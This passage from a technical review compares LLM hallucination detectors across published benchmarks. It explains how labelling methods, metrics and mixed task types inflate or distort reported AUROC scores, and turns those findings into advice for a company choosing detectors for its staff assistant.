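The likely explanation, found in an appendix, is that Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score on the full test set, using the same rule as in the main evaluation. If high scores went with correct answers instead of hallucinated ones, this rule would reverse the scores, and an AUROC of 0.45 would appear as 0.55. The rule requires labels, which a team won't have for new answers in a live system.

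This rule makes no practical difference for a detector at 0.80, because the direction of its scores is clear, but it matters for weak results. By a rough calculation, a detector that gave random scores to HumanEval's 33 test answers would average an AUROC of about 0.59 under the rule. AUROCs in the 0.50s may therefore come from a detector that has no ability or one whose scores point the wrong way.

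Some entries are also identical when they shouldn't be. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalised entropy have the same AUROC on 13 of the 17 datasets. Length-normalised entropy should use the probabilities of several sampled answers, but when those are missing, Li and colleagues' program uses the token probabilities of the single main answer, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. The matching entries are probably both perplexity, so they aren't separate evidence for length-normalised entropy.

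Even more strangely, the AUROCs for HaloScope, another method based on internal states, are identical to the last reported digit for the two smaller Llama models on nine datasets. Different models write different answers, so this is very unlikely to be chance, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. These problems don't affect the main pattern, but they are a good reason to check any single table cell before basing a decision on it.

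### What the extra accuracy costs

Li and colleagues timed each detector on up to 100 answers by Llama-3.2-3B, using one data-centre graphics processor. The times include most of the preparation each detector needs.

| Detector | Seconds for up to 100 answers | Extra generations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 1 |
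| MIND | 84.3 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 1 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | 441.1 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 5 |
| SelfCheck-BERT | 444.0 | 5 |

Generating the extra answers takes up nearly all of the sampling methods' running time. SelfCheck-NLI takes more than four seconds to generate its samples and about a twentieth of a second to score an answer against them. Self-evaluation takes much longer than stated confidence because the model writes an average of 68 tokens before giving its verdict, compared with about three for a confidence rating.

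SAR weights the uncertainty of sampled answers by how similar they are in meaning. Its listed time of 5.1 seconds is probably too low, because SAR needs the same five samples as SelfCheckGPT and the figure seems to leave out the time to generate them. With sampling included, SAR probably takes about as long as the others.

The absolute times would differ on other hardware or through a provider's API, but the number of extra generations is more comparable across setups. Li and colleagues found that detectors that need little compute often came close to the sampling methods, which generate repeated answers, on question answering. The sampling methods were more competitive on reasoning and code.

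### The results closest to the staff assistant

The RAGTruth-based answers in OpenHalDet are the closest match to the staff assistant, and the company can run only detectors that work from text alone. Of these, SelfCheck-NLI, a sampling method, did best on all four models, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.71. Stated confidence scored between 0.60 and 0.68 with a small fraction of the computation. These results don't justify bringing back the sampling methods the company dropped.

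The largest comparison covers 16 detectors but omits the company's two main candidates, an entailment model that compares the answer with the retrieved passages and a separate LLM judge. Self-evaluation is the closest to the judge, because Li and colleagues repeat the full prompt, including any passages, when they ask the model to assess its answer. It scored 0.73 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.59 with Llama-3.2-3B, 0.57 with Qwen3-8B and 0.54 with Qwen3-14B. A small model checking its own answer is a poor substitute for a strong judge, but these scores show that a model can be unreliable at assessing answers even when it has the source.

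Li and colleagues describe HalluMix, which Emery, Goitia and colleagues published in 2025, as a test of open-source and closed-source systems, mainly products that check whether a source supports an answer. It includes summaries and answers based on several documents. For a team choosing among such products, it is more relevant than OpenHalDet, which compares methods from academic research. The team still has to check that the versions on offer are the ones that Emery and colleagues tested.

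### Comparisons with human labels

GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels in OpenHalDet. In two other comparisons, people decided which answers contained hallucinations.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied six types of detection method on four datasets. Two of them, Begin and HaluEval, supplied existing answers with labels, which the researchers used to compare the detectors with human judgment. For the other two, 37 language models answered the questions, and the researchers used those answers to see how detector scores changed with model size and settings, so the large number of models adds little to the evidence on accuracy.

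The methods included Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, and GPT-4 as a judge. Q² generates questions about an answer and checks whether answering them from the source gives the same results. K-BertScore measures how similar the answer is to the source, and the consistency model from the UniEval package estimates whether their facts agree. The researchers also combined five of the scores, including GPT-4's, into an ensemble.

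| Data | GPT-4 (F1) | Critic (F1) | Q² (PRAUC) | K-BertScore (PRAUC) | Consistency (PRAUC) | Ensemble (PRAUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Begin TC | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Begin WoW | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
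| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Kulkarni and colleagues used two different measures to evaluate the methods. GPT-4 and Critic return a yes or a no, so they have a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated and correct answers according to how common each is. The other methods return a score, and they have a PRAUC, the area under a plot of precision against recall. GPT-4 has the highest average, and its lowest result, 0.66, is better than any other method's lowest. But its lead over the ensemble has no clear meaning, because it compares a weighted F1 of 0.74 with a PRAUC of 0.72.

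Comparing detectors on the same dataset is safer than comparing scores across datasets. Critic scores 0.83 on one part of Begin and 0.49 on HaluEval dialogue, even though both contain conversations. The ensemble has a good average, but its scores range from 0.96 down to 0.42, and the researchers' own baseline would beat the lowest.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the methods seldom agreed. On Begin, the consistency model's scores tended to fall when GPT-4's rose. In two parts of Begin, the consistency model and K-BertScore were both correct on more than 80% of the answers, but only because they labelled every answer as hallucinated and most of the answers were. They therefore appeared to agree with each other and with the better detectors, although neither had separated hallucinated answers from the rest.

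The methods sometimes disagreed because they rewarded different behaviour. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. GPT-4 and Critic scored these refusals well because a refusal contains no false claim, while K-BertScore scored them badly because they had little in common with the source. A team has to decide how to treat refusals before it can judge which method was right. GPT-4 and the models in this study are now several generations old, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how current judges would perform.

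People ask chatbots messier questions than most benchmarks contain. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a test called AuthenHallu from 400 real conversations that people had with 25 language models in 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two answers. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, a base rate of 31%.

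Ren and colleagues then asked six openly available models whether each answer contained a hallucination. The judges received no source documents and no examples.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 72% | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54% | 50% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 49% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 46% | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 28% | 0.38 |

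Even the best judge missed more than a third of the hallucinations, and its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 17% of the correct answers. Gemma-3-27B caught more hallucinations but flagged about 28% of the correct answers. Mistral-7B had a lower F1 than the 0.48 that flagging every answer would give. The largest judge, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse than two models less than half its size, so a team can't choose a judge by size alone.

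Two attempts to improve the results made little difference. Showing the judge the first exchange when it assessed the second raised Qwen-3-32B's F1 from 63.9% to 64.3%, but lowered it for the other five models. Majority votes among three or five models reached at most 62.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the majority is often wrong because the models make many of the same mistakes.

The human annotators had trouble too. Three of them independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the researchers scored the annotators against each other, the average F1 was 0.74. The best judge's F1 of 0.64 looks less poor compared with that average than with a perfect score. One annotator labelled the other 200 alone.

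AuthenHallu's labels also cover more than false statements. When a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug instead, the annotators recorded a hallucination because the answer didn't match the request. About a third of the hallucinations are like this. The company would instead apply its faithfulness rule and give its judge the documents, so AuthenHallu's results are a reason for caution about judges without a source, but they don't predict how well a judge would work on the staff assistant.

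### One dataset, two winners

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on answers from four very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 600 answers. A program labelled each answer by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer.

When Cherif pooled all 600 answers, self-evaluation had the best AUROC, at 0.69, followed by self-consistency, which measures agreement among five answers, at 0.64. Averaging the AUROCs for each combination of model and dataset reversed the order, with self-consistency at 0.69 and self-evaluation at 0.63. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the study doesn't establish which method is better.

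The reversal depends heavily on a few answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, only 5 of 200 answers were hallucinated, all by one model. Self-consistency scored 0.93 there, and the separate averages give those five errors a lot of weight. The other three models made no errors on ARC-Challenge, so AUROC can't be calculated for them there. In the pooled calculation, a detector can raise its AUROC by telling the datasets apart, even if it can't find errors within either one. The hallucination rate was 93% on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often get wrong, so scoring those answers above the ARC-Challenge answers improves the pooled AUROC.

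The remaining four detectors did worse. An entailment model scored 0.58, semantic entropy 0.53, an LLM judge 0.51 and a pipeline that searched for evidence 0.45. Cherif reversed the scores of the last three after finding that they tended to be higher for correct answers. The reversal lowered the evidence pipeline's pooled result, which would have been 0.55 with the original scores. Cherif advises teams to check the direction of a detector's scores on labelled data before using it.

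The company shouldn't drop its entailment model or its judge because of these results. TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge don't supply a source passage for the answer, so the entailment model had little to check against. Cherif ran all the language models on one free graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, which rules out a strong judge. The result for semantic entropy deserves more attention because it agrees with OpenHalDet's. But both studies used only five samples, and Li and colleagues replaced the usual entailment model with one that would run on their system.

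### From the comparisons to a shortlist

All four studies with results found that detectors' performance varied widely between datasets or models, and none found a detector that was best throughout. The agreement is convincing because the studies used different labels, tasks and detectors. The comparisons are therefore more useful for ruling detectors out, or for deciding which to try, than for choosing the best one.

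A team that runs its own model and can label several hundred answers could reasonably try SAPLMA and MIND. Perplexity is worth testing alongside them because it needs no labels and almost no extra computation. If a trained probe can't beat perplexity on the team's own answers, the labelling hasn't improved detection.

A team with only text and no source should start with self-evaluation or stated confidence, and add SelfCheckGPT if it can generate the extra samples. Self-evaluation in its original form needs a token probability, but Li and colleagues' program can also use the written verdict, which gives a yes or no instead of a graded score. Semantic entropy is harder to recommend at five samples per answer. A team that tries it should use more samples and apply it to short answers.

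The comparisons don't change the company's shortlist, but they offer stronger support for its baseline (stated confidence) than for its main candidates (the entailment model and the LLM judge). None of the four studies tested a 2026 frontier model as a judge, and none compared a current judge with an entailment model on the same document-based answers. Because judges differed so much in AuthenHallu, the company should try at least two from different model families. It should also include a cheap one, since a larger judge may cost more without catching more errors.

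## What a published detector score can and cannot tell you

The side-by-side comparisons don't give the company enough evidence on its main candidates, so its team will also have to read the scores that researchers and vendors report for individual detectors. Each score describes how a detector did on a particular set of answers with particular labels. If the answers or the labels change, the score can change a lot, and a different detector may score highest.

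### What goes into a score

Belikova and Rykov express this as a formula. A benchmark B is a set of labelled answers with a rule for scoring them, and the score of a detector d on it is

S(d; B) = average over the answers in B of μ(detector's label, benchmark's label)

The function μ measures agreement, and for plain accuracy it is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. AUROC compares pairs of answers, so it doesn't fit the formula exactly, but it depends on B just as much. Two scores are comparable only if their benchmarks contain similar answers, label the same kinds of errors and use the same unit of text.

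Some benchmarks, such as RAGTruth, contain errors that models made while doing an ordinary task. Others, such as HaluEval, contain hallucinated answers that a language model was instructed to write, which can be much easier to detect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, report that a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which both contain natural errors. When they plotted the answers by their embeddings, HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its correct answers, while the natural errors were mixed in with the correct ones. The classifier had probably learned to recognise errors written on instruction.

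Benchmarks also differ in which errors they count. A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a wrong deadline from a harmless addition, whereas FaithBench, a benchmark of summaries, separates "benign" hallucinations from "unwanted" ones. A detector that flags the Oktoberfest remark could therefore gain points on one benchmark and lose them on another. RAGTruth labels contradictions and unsupported additions separately. If most of the errors in a test are contradictions, a detector can score well overall while missing many unsupported additions.

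The unit of text also affects the score. Belikova and Rykov give an illustrative example in which one span prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00. They also ran an experiment on Mu-SHROOM, a collection of answers in which several people marked the hallucinated parts of each answer. The experiment used 154 English answers, with about eleven annotators each, and no detector. One annotator's marks served as the prediction and the other annotators' marks as the reference. The majority reference contains only the characters that more than half of the other annotators marked, while the union reference contains every character that any of them marked.

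| Measure | What it rewards | Score against the majority | Score against the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | identical start and end points | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character F1 | shared characters | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | spans that lie inside a reference span | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The same human marks score anywhere from 0.07 to 0.75, depending on the metric and the reference. A detector that scores 0.60 would be close to human level on character F1 against the majority, but well below it on Span Coverage F1 against the union. Belikova and Rykov, who proposed Span Coverage F1, show that it is easy to exploit, since marking a single character inside each reference span gives a perfect 1.00 while covering about 3% of the hallucinated text. For the staff assistant, only response-level scores matter.

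### Labels from word overlap

A benchmark with thousands of answers needs thousands of labels, and checking that many by hand is expensive. Many researchers therefore let a program compare each answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, which researchers developed for judging summaries, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Its precision P is the share of the answer's words in that series, and its recall R is the share of the reference's words. The score combines them:

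ROUGE-L F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A common rule labels an answer as hallucinated if this score is below 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of this practice, gives an example. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". One of the answer's twelve words matches, so P is 1/12, R is 1 and the score is 0.15, and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, the rule does this to every correct answer longer than five words.

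The rule also accepts wrong answers. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", half the words match and the score is 0.5.

### Six detectors with two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much these labels distort detector scores. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. The six detectors run on the answers were perplexity, length-normalised entropy, semantic entropy, EigenScore, eRank and LogDet. The last two measure how widely the model's internal states are spread.

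They then calculated every AUROC twice, changing only the labels. The first set of labels came from ROUGE-L and the second from GPT-4o-mini, which compared the meaning of each answer with the reference. GPT-4o-mini could also label an answer as a refusal, which the researchers counted as a hallucination. Each cell below gives the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels first, then the AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels.

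| Detector | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, SQuAD | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, SQuAD | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.733 → 0.789 | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.516 → 0.500 | 0.843 → 0.627 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 → 0.605 | 0.558 → 0.611 | 0.563 → 0.636 | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.734 → 0.657 | 0.586 → 0.596 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.707 → 0.705 | 0.769 → 0.832 | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.784 → 0.701 | 0.726 → 0.707 |
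| EigenScore | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.720 → 0.638 | 0.752 → 0.734 | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.803 → 0.648 | 0.775 → 0.652 |
| eRank | 0.825 → 0.632 | 0.754 → 0.621 | 0.717 → 0.660 | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.518 → 0.511 | 0.851 → 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.511 → 0.515 | 0.521 → 0.536 | 0.604 → 0.509 | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.562 → 0.518 | 0.843 → 0.606 |

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, perplexity's score falls from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower score. Measured from the starting score, the drop is about 31%. Perplexity loses about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

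Eight of the 36 scores rose after relabelling, including all three for length-normalised entropy on Llama. Perplexity and semantic entropy also have slightly higher averages on Llama with the judge's labels, so the "illusion" in the title mostly applies to Mistral's answers and to the detectors based on internal states.

The top detector on NQ-Open also changed, from eRank for both models under ROUGE-L to semantic entropy under the judge. Semantic entropy did poorly in OpenHalDet and HalluScan, where it had five samples per answer. It may have done better here because it had ten samples and the questions called for short answers.

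No AUROC in the table is below 0.50, as in OpenHalDet, possibly because the researchers reversed some scores. The entries close to 0.50 are therefore weak evidence.

Long answers probably explain much of Mistral's result. The prompt asked for brief replies, but the models often gave longer ones. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct, so the two methods disagreed on at least three answers in ten. The researchers repeated the test with five short sample answers in the prompt. The two methods then marked similar shares of Llama's NQ-Open answers correct (28.1% and 29.2%), and perplexity's average AUROC on Llama was 0.78 with either set of labels. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.804 to 0.632 when the labels changed.

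### What people thought of the labels

To see which labels people agree with, the researchers selected 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, deliberately including cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Three annotators assessed each answer and agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.80.

ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. The judge's precision was 73.6% and ROUGE-L's was 40.1%, so people accepted about three in five of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations. The paper's abstract rightly calls ROUGE's precision extremely low. But the section on the human study twice says ROUGE has high precision, and also says it misses many errors. Both claims contradict the paper's table.

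An appendix describes all 200 answers as conflicts between the two methods, which can't be right either. If every answer were a conflict, exactly one method would have labeled each as hallucinated, and the two recall figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 191%, so the methods must have agreed on many of the answers.

When ROUGE-L and the judge disagree about an answer, one of them is wrong, so a sample with extra disagreements makes both look worse than they would on ordinary answers. The study is good evidence for preferring the judge's labels to ROUGE-L's on answers like Mistral's, but it doesn't provide a general error rate for either. The judge's labels also contain mistakes, so the AUROC of 0.584 they give for perplexity is a better estimate than ROUGE-L's 0.852, but still not exact.

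### Answer length as a detector

The researchers also tested a detector that scores answers only by length, treating longer ones as riskier. With ROUGE-L labels, its AUROC on Mistral's NQ-Open answers was 0.934, higher than any of the six real detectors. With the judge's labels, it was 0.634. The detector had mostly identified answers that ROUGE-L rejects for being long.

More sophisticated detectors can benefit in the same way, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and flags the answer when the product is low. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens gets 0.9³ = 0.73 and an answer of twelve gets 0.9¹² = 0.28. The longer answer looks riskier even though the model was equally sure of every token. Labels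 based on ROUGE-L are also biased against long answers, so the detector and the labels make the same mistake, which raises the detector's AUROC.

Santilli and colleagues prove that label errors can change the ranking of detectors when the errors correlate with the detectors' scores, which they call mutual bias. Errors unrelated to the scores may pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method. They tested eight methods on four datasets and four models. Using answer length as the detector did well when several overlap and similarity metrics supplied the labels, but it came last when LLM judges did.

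*The Illusion of Progress* claims that simple length measures rival or exceed semantic entropy, but its results with the judge's labels support only a weaker claim. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of ten replies had a mean AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Without sample answers, semantic entropy's lead was larger. However, the length of a single answer beat perplexity on Mistral in both settings, and it is easy to measure. If a published detector hasn't been compared with answer length, the company can test this on its own answers in a spreadsheet.

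### When an LLM judge supplies the labels

Using an LLM judge to label the answers reduces these problems. Santilli and colleagues compared seven labelling methods with human labels on 450 answers, and the LLM judges matched the human labels most closely. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, a judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 answers. It found 93% of the hallucinations, with a precision of 89%. The researchers first labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, but then re-examined every disagreement, which may have moved their labels towards the judge's.

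Even random mistakes in the labels affect a score. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that are each wrong with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If one label in ten is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.78. The better of two detectors still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

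This arithmetic applies when half the answers are hallucinated. The effect is much larger when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and one label in ten is wrong. The labeller marks 90 hallucinated answers and 90 correct ones as hallucinated, so half the answers with that label are correct, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.67.

Judges also make systematic mistakes, which can favour one detector over another. A judge that sees only a list of acceptable answers may reject a correct answer that the list omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 26 answers that a benchmark labelled incorrect but that people who looked up the facts considered correct. Judges with only the reference answers gave them an average score of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges that also received retrieved facts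 gave them averages of 0.65 to 0.78. GPT-4o-mini labelled OpenHalDet using lists of acceptable answers, so some correct answers there may also be labelled incorrect.

Feng and colleagues also showed how such gaps can affect a decision. They compared several rules for converting a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is correct. Their labels came from exact matching, a strict form of word overlap that rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. The rules that looked best with these labels did worse than the unconverted confidence when people labelled the same 141 answers. A system that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would, using those rules, accept 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and reject only 8 more wrong ones. On 144 new answers, the difference was smaller and may have been due to chance.

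A judge may also grade contrary to the reference answer it is supposed to follow. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade against the replacements. With plausible replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. With random replacements, it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 lost only one or two percentage points in either case, so newer models may have much less of this problem. But many published scores use labels from older judges. If the company's handbook gives a deadline that differs from the usual one, such a judge could label an answer that matches the handbook as wrong.

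Judges can also make the same mistakes as the models they assess. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models. This could inflate the score of any detector that measures uncertainty. Such a detector misses a wrong date that the model repeats every time, and if the judge makes the same mistake, the miss counts as a success. Santilli and colleagues warn of a similar problem when the same model supplies both the labels and the detector's scores.

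Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating a detector's AUROC with several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the variation that came from the choice of judge. Averaging also leaves researchers less room to pick labels that favour a particular method. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods on 12.5% of the datasets with averaged judges, but on 44% when Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately chose the labelling method that suited it best. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make, as Feng and colleagues point out, so someone still has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

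### Questions to ask about a published score

The team can ask the same questions about a figure in a research paper or on a vendor's website:

1. Did a model make the errors while doing an ordinary task, or did someone create them for the test?
2. What counted as an error, and who or what applied the labels? If it was a program or a judge, how often did people agree with it?
3. Does the score apply to whole answers, claims or spans, and which measure is it?
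4. What share of the answers was hallucinated, and how well would a trivial detector do, such as one that flags everything or goes by length?
5. Did the detector learn from examples in the same dataset, or did the researchers set its threshold on the test answers?
6. At the recommended threshold, how many hallucinations does it catch and how many correct answers does it flag?

Chen and colleagues published the impressive-looking F1 of 99.6% for HaluEval as a warning. They answer most of the questions about that score in their paper.

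| Question | The 99.6% result | The staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | a model told to hallucinate | a model trying to answer correctly |
| Source of the labels | the instruction to hallucinate, with no human check | the personnel department |
| Length of the source text | typically about 320 characters | often several pages |
| Share of hallucinated answers | 50% | unknown, probably much lower |
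| F1 from flagging everything | 67% | lower, because fewer answers are hallucinated |
| Training data | labelled examples | ten labelled answers so far |

The results on natural errors, 66% to 69%, are a better guide. Flagging everything would score about 45% on RAGTruth's question-answering data and 52% on TRIVIA+, so the classifier learned something useful, but far less than the 99.6% score implies.

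Even if the HaluEval result carried over, the company could still get many false alarms. An F1 of 99.6% with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers allows a false alarm rate of up to about 0.8%. If only 2% of the assistant's answers were hallucinated, a detector with that rate would produce 20 real detections and nearly 8 false alarms per 1,000 answers, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

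## Why a detector that works on one dataset fails on another

A correct published score can still be a poor guide to the company's own data, as the 99.6% on HaluEval showed. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a detector can score well on RAGTruth without being much good at finding hallucinations, even though the dataset's errors are natural and people labelled them.

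### A detector that could tell the tasks apart

RAGTruth contains three tasks: answering everyday questions from supplied passages, summarising news articles, and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data in JSON format. In one example of the last task, called data-to-text, the data for a restaurant in Santa Barbara has "no" under WiFi, but the model's description mentions free WiFi.

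ReDeEP is a white-box detector for answers based on a source. It combines two signals from inside the model: how much the model attends to the source and how much it seems to add from its training. Its developers reported some of the best results on RAGTruth, but only for the three tasks combined. Dubanowska and colleagues calculated its AUROC for each task separately.

| Model that wrote the answers | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All three together |
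|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For every model, the combined score is higher than any single-task score. On LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text answers, ReDeEP is worse than chance, so it tends to rank correct answers as riskier than hallucinated ones.

When a dataset mixes tasks with very different hallucination rates, a detector can score well just by recognizing the task. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else, without examining the answer's content. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP, 0.71 for SEP and 0.70 for SAPLMA.

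A detector that reads internal states can easily pick up the same clue. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's internal states to recognise the JSON prompts, and it made no mistakes. ReDeEP probably relies on the task, because its weak results within each task leave few other explanations for the 0.73, but this experiment doesn't prove it.

### How a useless score reaches 0.72

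The effect is easy to reproduce by counting pairs. Suppose 86 of 100 data-to-text answers and 46 of 100 summaries are hallucinated. A "detector" scores every data-to-text answer 1 and every summary 0. AUROC counts a pair with tied scores as half right.

| Hallucinated answer | Correct answer | Pairs | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | Summary | 86 × 54 = 4,644 | 4,644 |
| Data-to-text | Data-to-text | 86 × 14 = 1,204 | 602 |
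| Summary | Summary | 46 × 54 = 2,484 | 1,242 |
| Summary | Data-to-text | 46 × 14 = 644 | 0 |
| Total | | 8,976 | 6,488 |

The pooled AUROC is 6,488 ÷ 8,976 = 0.72. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC would also be 0.5 if both tasks had the same share of hallucinated answers, so the extra 0.22 comes entirely from the difference in those shares.

The same problem could arise with the staff assistant. If it begins to summarise long policies as well as answer questions, and the summaries are longer and more often wrong than the answers, a detector that only reacts to length will score well on a test that mixes the two. The team should calculate AUROC separately for each kind of request.

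### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained their own logistic regression probes on LLaMA-2 7B's internal states. The best probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, but only 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 0.51, while a probe trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.69. The internal states therefore contained information about SQuAD errors, but the probe trained on RAGTruth didn't use it.

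ReDeEP has the same weakness in a less obvious form. A team must tune its settings, and the results depend on which dataset they use to do so. On LLaMA-3 8B's answers to questions from the Dolly dataset, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

There are two reasons to be careful with the fall from 0.80 to 0.51. First, the labelling method changed along with the data. People labelled RAGTruth, while a language model, LLaMA-3 70B, labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. Second, the AUROC figures for the logistic regression probe look like balanced accuracy. In most rows they equal the average of the recall for hallucinated and correct answers, as AUROC does when it is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The probe's F1 of 0.33 on SQuAD suggests that it gave most answers the same verdict. A badly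 placed threshold could cause that even if the probe's scores still partly separated hallucinated answers from correct ones.

The results for LLaMA-3 8B make it less likely that a bad threshold is the whole explanation. The RAGTruth probe flagged 26% of the hallucinated SQuAD answers and, by the same reasoning, about 25% of the correct ones. It flagged some answers and not others, but its verdicts were almost unrelated to which answers were hallucinated.

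Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that every method they tested is no better than random on unfamiliar data. Their own tables contain a few exceptions, such as SAPLMA's 0.65 on data-to-text answers after training on summaries. They also say that their results don't rule out a better method. Their advice to researchers starts with a rigorous definition of hallucination, followed by five checks:

1. Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training data, such as the task.
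2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it needs no labels for training.
4. If it is supposed to detect truth, check that it obeys basic logic. They cite earlier work in which adding negations to the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.
5. Try to mark the wrong part of the answer as well as flag the whole.

They also suggest narrower detectors for clearly defined problems, such as whether the model has information about the person or thing it is writing about. The company doesn't need to run all these checks, but it can look for the first three in any paper or vendor report.

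### Four causes and the damage each one does

A detector can also fail on new data without relying on a shortcut like the JSON format. The kinds of error may change, as may how often they occur, or a different model may write the answers. The cause matters because a team can correct a threshold with some labelled examples, but changing the threshold won't fix a detector that ranks answers badly.

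A detector's ranking gets worse as soon as the shortcut it relies on stops working. For example, a probe that relies on JSON prompts has no signal to use on SQuAD, which contains none.

A changed mix of errors can also lower AUROC, even when the detector handles each kind of error as well as before. Suppose its AUROC is 0.90 for contradictions and 0.60 for unsupported additions, measured against the same correct answers. The overall AUROC is an average weighted by how common each kind is:

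- 80% contradictions: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84
- 20% contradictions: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66

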